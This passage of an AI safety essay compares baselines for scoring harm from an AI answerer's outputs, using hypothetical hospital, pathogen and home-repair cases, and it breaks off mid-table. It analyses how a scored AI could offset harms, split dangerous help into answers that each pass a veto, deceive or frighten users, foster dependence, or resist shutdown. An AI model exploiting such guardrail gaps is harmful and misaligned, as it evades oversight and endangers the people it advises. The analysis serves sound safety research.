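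### Undoing, repairing and paying

People use *offsetting* to mean undoing a benefit, repairing a harm, or making up for a harm with an unrelated good. F and the agent that puts the vase back undo a benefit. The other two need separate treatment because a rule against one kind of offsetting may be a bad rule for the others.

Repairing a harm is usually welcome. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) considers an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase inside, and Vika adds that strangers could come in. Closing the door undoes an effect of the agent's own action, just as putting the other vase back on the belt does, but here it is the right thing to do. The paper distinguishes the two cases by whether the effect being undone is part of the task's objective, as keeping the vase on the belt intact is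 and having an open door is not.

An answerer often repairs harm by correcting its answer. Suppose it recommends treatment C, which would kill 400 of the 1,000 patients, and then withdraws the advice before anyone has taken the drug. The number of survivors rises from 600 to 780, and with a weight of 0.5 the deviation penalty falls by 90. If the answerer instead undoes the good effect of A, the number of survivors falls from 936 to 780 and the penalty falls by 78. The deviation penalty rewards both changes because both bring the hospital closer to the baseline. Clipped excess harm rewards only the correction, since the score falls from 180 to 0 when the answerer withdraws C and stays at 0 when it undoes A.

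Philosophers who write about offsetting mostly have the third meaning in mind. *The moral inefficacy of carbon offsetting*, by John, Askell and Wilkinson, describes a case in which Hiroki drops a brick over Gemma's foot. If he catches it in time, he prevents the harm. If it breaks a bone and he pays her hospital bills, he compensates her, though he has still harmed her. If he gives money to a charity that protects bricklayers' feet, he does neither, because other people get the benefit. In a more extreme case, Marvin burns down a house with a family of six inside and then pays for fire safety elsewhere. His donation prevents at least as many deaths, but it doesn't make the arson acceptable.

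John and colleagues argue that ordinary carbon offsetting resembles Marvin's donation more than Hiroki's catch, contrary to John Broome and William MacAskill, who had held that people who offset their emissions prevent the harm those emissions would have done. Because weather is chaotic, a flight over the Atlantic in May and new trees in the Congo Basin in June don't cancel out, even if they involve the same amount of carbon. Decades later, storms and droughts occur at different times and places than they otherwise would have, and different people die in them. A filter on a factory's chimney is an exception, because it catches the carbon before it gets out.

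If F's autumn deaths fall at random, the outbreak has the same pattern. The total stays at 220, but about 146 people die who would have lived, and about as many live who would have died. This may not matter to someone who cares only about the number of deaths. But anyone who thinks that saving one patient can't make up for killing another needs a measure that counts the two groups separately, and comparing totals with the inaction baseline doesn't do that.

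### Cancelling over a whole deployment

The same thing can happen with the measure that Bengio and colleagues use for the system as a whole. Their per-answer veto compares each answer with withholding it, but their trajectory-level measure compares an entire deployment with a policy of never answering. For a harm event H, it is

max(0, logit P(H if the guarded system answers) − logit P(H if it never answers))

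The "guarded system" is the predictor together with its veto. The probabilities come from an ideal honest predictor with the same data, not from the predictor being assessed, so a dishonest predictor can't improve its result by underestimating harm.

Because the measure compares only two overall probabilities, a fall in the log-odds of harm can cancel a later rise. Suppose H is an epidemic within the next five years, and its probability is 10% if the system never answers. Early on, the system gives advice about vaccines that reduces the probability to 2%. Later, three answers help someone grow a pathogen:

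| | Probability of an epidemic | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| The system never answers | 10% | |
| After the vaccine advice | 2% | −1.69 |
| After the first answer about the pathogen | 3.5% | +0.56 |
| After the second | 5.9% | +0.56 |
| After the third | 10% | +0.56 |

The trajectory-level measure is zero, although the three answers together multiply the probability of an epidemic by five. The veto doesn't stop them either if its threshold is ln 2 (0.69), because each answer stays below it. This is Marvin's kind of offsetting, since the people who die in an epidemic from the laboratory may not be the people the vaccines protected.

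The cancellation happens because the measure clips only the final difference. If the designers clipped the change from each answer and then added the results, the vaccine advice would count as zero and the total would be 1.69. Bengio and colleagues note that many answers that each pass the veto could add up to a large risk, so designers must separately check or assume that the whole deployment stays within its limit. The example shows that a deployment can also stay within the limit even when some of its answers do serious harm.

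Bengio and colleagues use the trajectory-level measure to classify predictors, not to select answers. They count a predictor as dangerous if its measured risk exceeds a limit the designers set, and their main theorem bounds the probability that training produces a dangerous one. Training must ignore the effects of a predictor's answers, so the cancellation leaves a gap in the classification but gives the predictor no incentive to offset anything.

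That could change if a developer trained several systems and deployed the one with the lowest measured risk. A system whose early answers had done a lot of good could then do a corresponding amount of harm and still be chosen. But it would gain nothing by doing the harm, since a system that gave only the vaccine advice would also score zero, because clipping removes the credit for making an epidemic less likely.

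## Comparing turn by turn: the stepwise baseline

If a measure of harm compares the actual world with one in which the AI never answered at all, lives saved by earlier answers can offset deaths caused by later ones. The stepwise baseline avoids this by keeping every earlier answer and removing only the current one.

Suppose the hospital follows answer A, and 960 of its 1,000 patients survive the spring. In summer, the hospital asks about their follow-up care. If the answerer stays silent, 24 of the survivors die in autumn. If it gives answer G, which tells the hospital to stop a medicine that the survivors still need, 180 die.

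| | Alive after autumn | Excess deaths, inaction baseline | Excess deaths from the second turn, stepwise baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then silence | 936 | −156 | 0 |
| A, then G | 780 | 0 | 156 |

G undoes everything A achieved. The inaction baseline shows no excess deaths after G, because as many patients are alive as if the answerer had never spoken. The stepwise baseline attributes all 156 deaths to G. For a patient who has survived the spring, G raises the risk of death from 2.5% to 18.75%. This multiplies the odds of death by nine, an increase of 2.20 in log-odds, so a guardrail with a threshold of ln 2 (0.69) withholds G.

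The stepwise baseline also reverses the incentive under a deviation penalty. With the inaction baseline, giving G lowers the penalty from 156 to 0. With the stepwise baseline, the penalty at the second turn is 0 for silence and 156 for G. Krakovna and colleagues explain that this baseline penalizes each change only once, when the agent receives its reward for it, so the agent gains nothing by reversing the change later. All their agents with this baseline left the rescued vase off the conveyor belt. Tong and colleagues also value the stepwise baseline because it never penalizes an agent for doing nothing.

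Vika points out that the stepwise baseline is more practical to construct because a designer needs to know only the state just before the present action, whereas the inaction baseline also depends on how long the agent has been running. This makes the forecast much easier for an answerer. The predictor can start from the hospital as it is today and estimate what happens if the next question gets no answer. With the inaction baseline, it might have to model a hospital that has done without the AI for several years.

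### Undoing within a single answer

The protection against G depends on where one turn ends and the next begins. For a first question, the stepwise baseline is the same as the no-answer baseline, so answer F, the drug that fails in autumn, still has no excess deaths and no deviation.

Yet F leads to the same deaths as A followed by G, 40 in spring and 180 in autumn. The stepwise baseline counts 156 deaths as harm if the second answer does the undoing, but none if the first answer does. A program that scores first answers by spring deaths prevented minus a deviation penalty therefore still selects F over A.

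This gap matters more for answers than for the agents in the simulations. Krakovna's agents moved one square at a time, so no single action could both rescue the vase and put it back. A single answer can contain a treatment plan for a whole year. Designers could split a long plan into separate instructions and test them one after another, but this wouldn't catch F, because the same drug saves patients in spring and fails in autumn.

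### Harm that arrives later

In its simplest form, the stepwise baseline compares the world just after an action with the world as it would have been at that moment without the action. This misses delayed harm. In an example by Vika, an agent drops a vase from a high-rise building. Just after the drop, the vase is intact in both worlds. By the time it hits the ground, the baseline already includes the drop, so the vase breaks in both worlds.

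The measure misses G's harm in the same way. On the day after the hospital reads G, all 960 survivors are alive, with or without it. By the time they die in autumn, G is an earlier answer, so the baseline includes its effects and the measure doesn't count the deaths against any later turn.

The usual remedy is a pair of *inaction rollouts*. These are forecasts that start from each of the two worlds and assume that the agent does nothing from then on. For answers a₁, a₂ and so on, and a number of harm events N, the excess harm of the answer at turn t is then

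E_t = N(a₁, …, a_t, then silence) − N(a₁, …, a_{t−1}, then silence)

Designers still have to decide how far ahead to forecast. Naiff and Goel count this among the main problems with the approach, because a short window misses slow effects. If the forecast for F stops in summer, F seems to prevent 160 deaths and cause none.

Turner and his co-authors compared the two forecasts at a single future moment, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up all later moments, with less weight on distant ones. If V is the quantity that the designers track and V_k is its value k steps ahead, then

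rollout value = (1 − γ) · (V₀ + γV₁ + γ²V₂ + …)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. It follows that a permanent loss beginning k steps ahead counts at γᵏ of its full size. With monthly steps and γ at 0.9, the loss of 156 lives four months ahead counts as about 102 lives. The same loss five years ahead counts as 0.3 of a life. A γ closer to 1 gives distant deaths more weight, but then the score depends heavily on forecasts of the distant future, which are harder to get right.

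### No reward for a correction

The stepwise baseline has a second problem even when the forecast is perfect. In the example of the agent that opens the front door to go shopping, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* shows that the rollout penalizes the agent, when it opens the door, for the vase that the wind will break. After that, the broken vase is the default outcome, so the agent has no incentive to close the door behind it. The paper therefore recommends measuring from the start of the episode.

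In Vika's red-light example, where the stakes are higher, a driving agent is rewarded for reaching the end of a straight road. Once it has accelerated, the car keeps moving at a constant speed unless the agent brakes. Ahead, a pedestrian is crossing at a red light. When the agent accelerates, the penalty is based on a forecast in which the agent does nothing afterwards, so it is immediately penalized for hitting the pedestrian, whether or not it brakes later. At the next step, hitting the pedestrian is already the default, so driving on adds no penalty, while braking changes the outcome and would probably be penalized. The inaction baseline instead compares the outcome with one in which the car never set off, so the agent has a reason to stop.

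An answerer is in the same position when a treatment needs a second instruction. Suppose a drug works only if the hospital gives a high dose for a week and then lowers it. The right day to lower it depends on blood tests, so the answerer can't give both instructions at once. If it recommends the high dose and then says nothing more, the hospital keeps the dose too high and 300 patients die. If it follows with the correction, 64 die. If it had said nothing from the start, 220 would have died.

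| | High dose, then silence | High dose, then correction |
|---|---|---|
| Total deaths | 300 | 64 |
| Clipped excess, stepwise, both turns | 80 + 0 = 80 | 80 + 0 = 80 |
| Deviation in survivors, stepwise, both turns | 80 + 0 = 80 | 80 + 236 = 316 |
| Clipped excess, inaction baseline | 80 | 0 |

The correction saves 236 lives. With clipped excess harm and the stepwise baseline, it gets no credit, because the penalty of 80 from the first turn stays whatever the answerer says next. With a deviation penalty, it adds a penalty of 236. Only the measure in the last row gives a program an incentive to issue the correction.

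A veto would let the correction through because the correction lowers the risk, but it might block the treatment before it begins. The high dose raises the forecast risk of death from 22% to 30%, which scores 0.42. A guardrail with a threshold of ln 2 (about 0.69) would release the instruction. With a threshold of 0.2, it would withhold the instruction, and the hospital would lose the 156 lives that the complete treatment would have saved.

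Raw excess harm does reward the correction. The first turn adds 80 deaths and the second removes 236, for a total of −156, which is also the difference between the complete treatment and silence from the start. The formula for E_t shows why the two numbers agree. The forecast in which the answerer falls silent after turn t is the outcome for that turn and the baseline for the next, so it drops out when the scores are added. What remains is

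E₁ + E₂ + … + E_T = N(all T answers) − N(silence from the start)

Raw stepwise scores therefore add up to the score measured against the inaction baseline. Naiff and Goel describe a penalty with a similar property. It applies to changes in the distance from a baseline, and the total depends only on how the final state compares with that baseline.

But if we add the raw scores this way, an early rescue can again offset a later harm. A contributes −156, G contributes +156, and the conversation scores zero. Clipping at every turn stops A from offsetting G, but it also removes the credit for correcting a dangerous dose. Vika regards this as a basic trade-off, since the structure that makes the stepwise baseline good at avoiding offsetting also makes it worse at penalizing delayed effects. She considers resetting the baseline after each reward as a compromise.

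In a comment on Vika's post, Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the early low-impact proposal, says that a system needs a basis for treating a dead pedestrian as bad and a pigeon flying off the road as fine. Vika replies that the baseline should encourage the agent to undo either effect, and that the distance measure should give the pedestrian's death more weight. For an answerer, the designers make this distinction when they specify the harm event, so the missing reward for corrections is a separate problem.

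Another reader suggests comparing both braking and driving on with the current state of the world, because killing someone changes the world more than stopping a car does. Alex Turner replies that this comparison gives an agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent is running now and could stay running, so letting someone switch it off would count as a large change.

### Silence halfway through a procedure

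Krakovna and colleagues show that a bad default makes the stepwise baseline too lenient. In their example, a self-driving car is on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash at almost every moment, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. Naiff and Goel generalize the objection to any task that requires a sequence of actions and becomes dangerous if the agent suddenly stops. Lindner and colleagues also note that doing nothing isn't always a safe policy, whether the agent does nothing from the start or only from the present step.

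This happens to an answerer when it guides someone through a procedure. Suppose a nurse in a remote clinic is inserting a tube to drain fluid from a patient's chest and asks for instructions after each step. Halfway through, the patient has a 40% chance of dying if the answerer falls silent. A careful instruction would reduce this to 2%, and a careless one to 30%. Both improve on silence, so both have a clipped score of zero and pass the veto. The guardrail in the poisoned toddler case had the same weakness, but here silence is dangerous because of the answerer's own earlier instructions rather than the tablets.

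A better default would help. For the car, the default could be to follow the road, though Krakovna and colleagues note that such a default is hard to define without referring to a particular task. Turner suggests training a deliberately "dumber" policy and using its choice at each step as the default, so that the baseline reflects what should normally happen. For the nurse, a simple system might always say to hold the tube still and call a surgeon. If that advice left a 5% risk, the careless instruction would score 2.10 against this baseline, and the guardrail would withhold the instruction.

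Designers can also judge a procedure as a whole. Naiff and Goel consider letting an agent choose its behaviour for a fixed number of steps and comparing all of those steps with doing nothing throughout. Inserting a chest drain is then compared with never starting, rather than with leaving the tube halfway in. However, the agent can again gain by offsetting within those steps, and harm that arises after them can still go uncounted. Naiff and Goel think offsetting may be tolerable over short periods, since people often want an agent to undo a temporary effect, such as an open door. Reversing something long afterwards is more dangerous, because other people may have made decisions that depend on it.

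This approach works best when the answerer knows the whole procedure in advance. If each instruction depends on what the nurse reports, then instead of a fixed list of steps, the designers have to evaluate a rule for choosing instructions that covers every report she might make.

### Many small increases

The stepwise baseline is updated after every answer, so each new answer is compared with a baseline that already includes the risk earlier answers created. A threshold that looks strict can therefore allow a large total increase in risk over a long conversation. Suppose the probability of an epidemic is 0.1% before a conversation about a pathogen. The threshold is 0.1 in log-odds and each answer adds 0.09, so every answer passes.

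| Answers given | Total increase in log-odds | Probability of an epidemic |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.25% |
| 20 | 1.8 | 0.60% |
| 50 | 4.5 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 9.0 | 89% |

The guardrail releases every one of these answers, and after twenty of them the epidemic is six times as likely as at the start. If a single answer had contained the same information, it would have scored 1.8 and the guardrail would have withheld it. Under this baseline, splitting an answer can therefore hide harm, just as combining two answers can. An asker who wants dangerous help can split the answer without the answerer's cooperation, by asking for it in small pieces.

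If every increase is positive and the forecasts assume the AI stays silent afterwards, designers can prevent this by dividing an overall limit among the answers. To keep the total below ln 2, each of twenty answers may add at most about 0.035, and each of a thousand may add at most about 0.0007. At a risk of 22%, an increase of 0.0007 is about a hundredth of a percentage point, and the predictor's errors could easily be larger.

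Bengio and colleagues suggest setting either a fixed threshold for each answer or a running budget, but only after designers have established how the changes from single answers combine into the change from the whole deployment. They leave the details of running totals, resets between conversations and changing thresholds to future work.

In their design, the scores aren't guaranteed to add up correctly. If the context includes the earlier answers, the guardrail takes them as given, as the stepwise baseline does, but it doesn't assume that the system will be silent afterwards. Suppose two halves of a recipe are useless separately and together raise the log-odds of harm by 0.6. If the scores assume later silence, the first half scores 0 and the second 0.6, which gives the right total. If the predictor instead predicts that the second half will follow, each half scores 0.6, and the total is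 twice the real increase. A budget based on these scores would run out too early. That error is on the cautious side, but other errors can go the opposite way.

### Answers that make silence more dangerous

An answer can also weaken later comparisons by making the asker dependent on the answerer. Suppose the hospital asks whether it still needs its own infection specialists. The answerer says no, and the hospital dismisses them. If the answerer gives no further advice, the risk of a deadly outbreak over the next year is now 25%, up from 5% when the hospital had the specialists.

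Later the answerer recommends a cheaper cleaning routine that leaves the risk at 20%. That is five percentage points lower than the risk if it stayed silent, so the clipped score is zero. Compared with the 5% risk that the hospital used to face, the advice would score 1.56 and the guardrail would withhold it. The advice passes now because the hospital has lost the people who would have kept it safe without the answerer, not because the advice has become any safer.

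The only chance to catch this is at the first turn, when the hospital asks about its specialists. Whether the guardrail does so depends on what the predictor assumes about later turns:

| Assumption about later turns | Risk if the system says to dismiss the specialists | Risk if it withholds that answer | Score | Verdict (α = ln 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answerer stays silent | 25% | 5% | 1.85 | Withhold |
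| It continues, and its advice is good | 6% | 5% | 0.19 | Release |
| It continues, and recommends the cheaper cleaning | 20% | 5% | 1.56 | Withhold |

A forecast that assumes later silence detects the dependence directly, because it shows what happens to a hospital with neither specialists nor advice. Bengio and colleagues' comparison lets the system keep answering later questions, so the predictor has to estimate what the system will say and how well that will work. If the predictor predicts the cleaning advice, the guardrail still withholds the first answer. If it predicts good advice, the guardrail releases the first answer and later releases the cleaning advice too, because silence has become so dangerous by then.

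The predictor could include the chance that the service breaks down or closes. If there is a 10% chance that the hospital gets no advice that year, the risk after dismissing the specialists is 0.9 × 6% + 0.1 × 25% = 7.9%. The score rises to 0.49, which is still below the threshold.

Assuming later silence also has a drawback. It treats every answer as though it might be the last, which penalizes any advice that needs a follow-up, such as the high dose that the hospital has to lower after a week. If the system will reliably give the second instruction, a forecast that includes later answers is more accurate. Designers could run both forecasts and have someone review any answer that passes only when later answers are included. That would flag both the dismissal of the specialists and, at a strict threshold, the high dose.

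*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) compares an agent's action with a safe default, the action that preserves the same intent while committing the agent to as little as possible in the outside world. A contract fixes this default in advance, so an operator can't see the charge and then choose the default that makes the action seem least risky. The same rule would stop a developer from replacing silence with a worse baseline after the fact. But it wouldn't detect the hospital's dependence, because the default is still silence and only the consequences of silence have changed.

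### Paying now to change later comparisons

Armstrong also argues, in a comment on Vika's post, that the stepwise penalty makes an agent inconsistent over time, meaning that the agent would give up some reward now to prevent itself from taking certain actions later.

For example, suppose a robot has to reach a blue button, and its designers penalize it for changing how quickly it could reach a red button, which it has no reason to press. Almost every step towards the blue button brings the robot closer to the red one or further from it than standing still would, so almost every step is penalized. Now suppose that the robot can reach the red button only by moving south, and that it can disable its southward movement for longer than the walk to the blue button takes. It is penalized once for doing so. It then can't reach the red button until the block ends, wherever it stands, so it can walk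 to the blue button without further penalty.

On a long enough journey, the single penalty is smaller than the sum of the others. The robot had no reason to go south, so it loses nothing it would have used. It gives up the option only because the option affects the comparison.

The trick works because the measure depends on what the agent is able to do. The baseline's reset at every step isn't the cause, since a robot measured against the starting state or the inaction baseline can gain from the same trick. Describing the disabled movement as a feature of the robot's surroundings, instead of a missing option, can make the robot consistent by definition, but it will still disable its movement. Self-restriction isn't always bad, and designers may be glad if a penalty leads an agent to gain one narrow ability instead of power in general.

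A count of deaths under later silence doesn't depend on what the answerer could say next, so an answerer scored this way gains nothing by restricting itself. It can still change later comparisons by influencing the asker. Suppose the harm event is an outbreak in the coming year, and the forecast looks no further ahead. Every year the answerer recommends a saving that leaves the risk at 20%. If the hospital keeps its specialists, each recommendation incurs a penalty of 1.56. If the answerer first persuades the hospital to dismiss them, it incurs a penalty of 1.85 once and none afterwards. After two recommendations, its total penalty is 1.85 instead of 3.12.

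A guardrail with a threshold of ln 2 would withhold the advice to dismiss the specialists. But a program that plans a whole conversation and merely subtracts these scores from the savings it achieves would have an incentive to give that advice first.

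## Harms that would have happened without the answer

Every baseline includes what people would have done without the answer, and some of that is dangerous. An answer can therefore lower its measured harm by pre-emption, which means preventing harm that the asker was about to cause. Both good safety advice and a lie that scares someone out of a risky plan can lower measured harm in this way.

### A dangerous repair

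Suppose a man asks an AI how to replace the wall switch of his electric cooker. If he gets no answer, he will turn the switch off and start work while the wires behind it are still live, with a 30% chance of injury. Warning him, truthfully, that the wires stay live until he cuts the power at the main board reduces the risk to 10%. Telling him, falsely, that replacing the switch himself is a crime reduces it to 5%, because most people who believe this give up.

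The answerer could also add harmful advice to the falsehood by telling him to cook indoors on a charcoal grill in the meantime. The fumes give him a 20% chance of poisoning, whatever he does about the switch. He stays unhurt only if he escapes both dangers, so his total risk is 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 = 24%.

| Answer | Risk of injury | Raw excess, in percentage points | Clipped rise in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
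| Silence | 30% | 0 | 0 |
| True warning | 10% | −20 | 0 |
| Falsehood | 5% | −25 | 0 |
| Falsehood and charcoal | 24% | −6 | 0 |
| Charcoal advice alone | 44% | +14 | 0.61 |

A program that selects the answer with the lowest raw excess returns the falsehood. A veto based on the clipped score does not distinguish between the falsehood and the warning. It also releases the falsehood when it is combined with the charcoal advice, because 24% is still below 30%. The charcoal advice alone scores 0.61, so a guardrail with a threshold of 0.5 would withhold it.

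The answer would also pass without the lie, since the true warning combined with the charcoal advice leads to a risk of 28%. Because the man's own plan was dangerous, any answer that stops it can do other damage and still pass. After the lie, an answer could add an independent risk of up to 26% without raising the total above 30%. For a careful man who would have called an electrician, at a risk of 1%, the charcoal advice alone would score 3.26. The guardrail therefore gives the least protection from bad advice to the people with the most reckless plans.

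The case-by-case measure of Richens and colleagues does count the harm from the charcoal. Take 100 such people, and suppose that anyone who gets hurt replacing the switch after hearing the falsehood would also have got hurt without it. The charcoal poisons 14 of the 70 who would have been unharmed if the AI had said nothing. But by this measure the falsehood on its own harms nobody and helps 25 people, while the warning helps only 20, so a program that maximizes the harm-penalized utility would still choose the falsehood.

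### What separates the warning from the lie

The injury figures leave out the repair itself. Suppose that everyone who hears the true warning still replaces the switch, but with the power off. The falsehood stops five in six people from trying and leaves the rest as careless as before. For 100 askers, the results are:

| Answer | Try the repair | Get hurt | Finish it safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 100 | 30 | 70 |
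| True warning | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Falsehood | 17 | 5 | 12 |

The falsehood prevents five more injuries than the warning but stops 78 people from making a safe repair. Designers want pre-emption like the warning, because it removes the danger and still lets the man do what he set out to do.

The falsehood also works only while people believe it. If an asker learns the truth about the law and returns to his original plan, his risk goes back to 30%. If more than one in five askers do this, the falsehood's average risk exceeds the warning's 10%. A predictor that accounts for this will rate the warning as safer, but a program that selects answers by the score then has an incentive to find lies that nobody will check.

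Some true answers work much like the lie. The answerer could describe the worst burns and leave out that cutting the power removes most of the danger. Every statement would be true, but the man would give up because the answerer withheld a fact. A filter for false statements would block the claim about a crime but miss this omission.

Consent changes how much pressure is acceptable. If the man writes that he keeps starting jobs he can't finish and wants someone to talk him out of this one, he has asked for the frightening description. But the asker isn't always the person at risk. If the man's wife asks how to stop him, the answerer could suggest that she show him the warning or hide his tools. Hiding the tools may well prevent more injuries, but it takes the decision away from him.

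The probabilities p₁ and p₀ don't reflect any of these differences, so designers have to judge them separately. OpenAI, for example, treats harm as only one of several concerns in its guidelines for how its models should behave. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the October 2026 version has five core values, including harm minimization, honesty and transparency, and human agency. It says models should help users make their own decisions. The falsehood would do well on harm minimization but fail on honesty and transparency and on human agency. OpenAI also acknowledged that its models don't yet fully reflect the guidelines.

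### Whether the asker's reactions are effects of the answer

The warning and the falsehood prevent injuries only by changing what the man decides to do. Designers could try to avoid the problem by leaving people's decisions out of the measure. In 2018, Alex Turner, who later helped develop attainable utility, examined this option for AI agents that must avoid side effects.

Turner was trying to solve a problem he called *clinginess*. A clingy agent avoids causing side effects and also stops other people from causing them. The problem arises because it is hard to say which effects are the agent's own. An agent could start a forest fire, persuade someone to start one, or set off a long chain of events that ends with someone starting one. In each case the fire happens if the agent acts and doesn't happen if it does nothing, so comparing the outcome with inaction doesn't distinguish them.

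In another of his examples, an agent pushes a vase to the left, and a person then decides to break it, which they could not have done if the agent hadn't moved it. Turner thinks the agent shouldn't be penalized for that decision. He proposes a turn-by-turn comparison, similar to the stepwise baseline, meant to penalize the agent only for its own effects. It counts only effects that occur in the end, so an agent can push a vase off a table and catch it without a penalty.

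Turner concludes that there may be a fundamental trade-off in deciding whether to penalize an agent for how people react to it. Such a penalty gives the agent an incentive to take away people's freedom to act. Without it, the agent can avoid other penalties by using threats or more direct coercion to make people do the damage. Ignoring people's reactions is therefore safe only if the agent can't get people to do damage for it.

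In a comment on the proposal, Krakovna agreed that leaving out human reactions gives an agent an incentive to channel its effects through people. She was less sure that penalizing the agent for those reactions would lead it to control people, because preventing people from acting is itself a large effect. The penalty might instead encourage the agent to avoid undue influence. Turner doubted that designers could penalize manipulation without making difficult value judgements. They would have to distinguish an agent that forces someone at gunpoint to break a vase from one that does something after which a person happens to break it.

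Almost all the effects of an AI's answer depend on how people react to it. In the repair example, the man gets hurt only after he reads the answer and decides what to do. If designers exclude every effect that depends on a human decision, all the answers in that example score zero, and so do instructions for making a poison. Designers therefore have to count reactions and accept some risk of clinginess.

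An AI that only answers questions can still control people by discouraging them. If a program selects answers about cycling, ladders and swimming in the sea by how few injuries follow, it does best by frightening people into staying at home. A deviation penalty can lead to a different kind of control, withholding information. In the discussion with Turner, one reader imagined an AI that develops a cure for cancer and keeps it secret, because sharing it would have the side effect of people curing patients. Turner agreed that this could happen.

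A veto on clipped excess harm creates less incentive to interfere with people's choices than selection does, because it gives no credit for discouraging people from risks they would have taken anyway. But it can still block accurate information because some readers would misuse it. Suppose a clear explanation of household wiring makes most people safer and a few overconfident. Whether the veto blocks the explanation depends on the balance between the two groups, even if the overconfident readers ignored every warning.

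### When another source would have done the same harm

Now suppose the answerer mistakenly tells the man that turning off the wall switch makes all the wires safe. He works less carefully, and his risk rises to 50%. If the answerer had stayed silent, he would have watched a popular video with the same mistake, and his risk would also have been 50%. The excess harm of the answer is therefore zero. The excess harm of the video is also zero, because without it the man would have relied on the answerer. Yet with neither, his risk would have been 30%.

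The answer can add little risk even if the backup isn't certain. If there had been a 90% chance that he would have found the video anyway, his risk without the answer would have been 48%, so the answer would have added only two percentage points.

Philosophers discuss such cases as the pre-emption problem, where "pre-emption" means that one cause forestalls another. In Ben Bradley's example, Batman drops dead of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the comparative account implies that the heart attack did him no harm.

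In a case from Alastair Norcross, Bobby Knight gets angry with a philosopher and chokes him. If Knight hadn't learned to control his anger, he would have torn the man's arms off. The comparative account implies that the choking was harmless, or even beneficial. The charcoal advice is similar when it comes with the falsehood, because it does harm as part of an answer that prevents something worse.

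David Boonin accepts the verdict on Knight. He compares it to a police officer who is about to write a $25 parking ticket but instead takes four quarters from the driver's car and feeds the meter. Taking the coins didn't harm the driver if there was no chance that the officer would have left the car alone. Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg object that Knight could have left the philosopher alone, even if he wouldn't have. If he had that option, they think it very implausible to deny that the choking was harmful. An answerer likewise has the option of giving the true warning without the charcoal advice, which a comparison with silence doesn't take into account.

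Justin Klocksiem argues that the relevant counterfactual depends on context. Suppose an attacker breaks the legs of someone whom a murderer would otherwise have killed. The attack seems harmful if we compare it with a world in which everyone leaves the victim alone, but harmless if we compare it with one in which the murderer kills them. Johansson and Risberg reply that this doesn't help with the Knight case, in which Knight chokes a man whose arms he would otherwise have torn off. The context is already fixed by that detail, and the choking still seems harmful.

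Neil Feit keeps the comparative account but adds that several events can harm someone together. On his view, a group of events harms a person if it is the smallest group without which the person would have been better off. The heart attack and the cannonball together harm Batman. Likewise, the answer and the video together raise the man's risk by 20 percentage points, although neither does so alone.

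Feit's view has more trouble with Knight. Knight never tore off anyone's arms, so that event can't be part of the group, and Feit includes Knight's rage instead. But Johansson and Risberg point out that if Knight would not have attacked at all without the rage, then the rage alone is the smallest group, which leaves out the choking. *Plural harm* argues that both Feit's view and a more recent version by Magnus Jedenheim Edling are fatally flawed.

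For free actions, Hanna instead asks how the victim would have fared if the agent had not acted on the same fundamental intention. Knight intended to hurt the philosopher and would have left him alone without that intention, so the choking was harmful. Johansson and Risberg change the story so that Knight chokes the philosopher to stop people from speaking in an annoying voice. If he hadn't choked him, he would have torn the man's arms off to stop him from writing boring papers. Because the two intentions differ, Hanna's account now implies that the choking was harmless, though the victim suffers just as much. The account would be even harder to apply to a program that picks answers by a score, since the program may not have any intentions.

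A simpler view is that an act harms someone if any available alternative would have left them better off. Johansson and Risberg reject this view because people could almost always help a stranger more, for instance by giving away everything they own. The view would also make nearly every answer harmful. In *The question‐centered account of harm and benefit*, Thieme tries to limit the alternatives by arguing that a situation raises a particular question about what is good for a person, and that only some acts are relevant to that question. A designer using this approach would still have to decide which other answers were relevant.

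Richens and colleagues handle these cases by distinguishing two kinds of harm. Suppose Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, and Eve would have stolen them if Alice hadn't. To calculate the *direct* harm, they remove Alice's theft but keep Eve's actual behaviour, which was to steal nothing. Bob would then have kept his clubs, so Alice harmed him. To calculate the *total* harm, they remove Alice's theft and let Eve respond by stealing the clubs herself. Bob loses them either way, so the harm is zero.

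Neither measure gives the intuitive verdict in every case. In one example, Alice steals $1 from Bob, which prevents a more effective thief from stealing $2. In another, Alice sees that Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and all she can do is shoot him first so that he dies painlessly. The causal models are identical, but intuitively Alice harms Bob in the first case and not in the second. Richens and colleagues use direct harm for the theft and total harm for the shooting, because Alice shot Bob to prevent the torture. A program with only the causal model could not make this choice.

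In the repair example, the direct measure counts the risk added by the charcoal. If designers hold fixed the decision the man makes about the switch after reading the falsehood, his risk is 5% without the charcoal and 24% with it, for a score of 1.79. But the measure doesn't count the benefit of the true warning, because the warning helps only by changing what the man does about the switch. The designers also have to treat his decision about the grill differently from his decision about the switch, even though he makes both after reading the same answer.

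### Risk relative to what is already available

AI developers face a similar problem when they decide whether to release a model. If a search engine or a competitor's model already offers the same dangerous help, the new model may seem to add little risk.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for AI capabilities that could lead to severe harm, such as the death or grave injury of thousands of people. OpenAI tracks a risk most closely only if it meets several criteria. One is that the risk is "net new", meaning that people without access to the most advanced ("frontier") AI models could not cause the outcome with existing tools, such as those available in 2021.

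The framework uses different comparisons for different risks. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it helps novices create known threats meaningfully more than unlimited access to the tools of 2021 would. For AI that speeds up AI research, OpenAI measures the model's effect against how its researchers worked in 2024. The High threshold for cybersecurity has no baseline year and depends on whether the model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks.

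OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, so a 2021 baseline excludes the help people now get from chatbots. But "unlimited access" also makes the comparison more demanding, because few novices would have found and used everything available in 2021. The novice trial described earlier used a later baseline, the internet of 2025 without language models.

The choice between a fixed date and a moving baseline matters most when several developers release models one after another. Suppose 2% of novices could complete a dangerous task with the tools of 2021, and each new model raises the success rate a little:

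| | Success rate | Score against the previous best | Score against 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools of 2021 | 2% | | |
| Developer 1's model | 3% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
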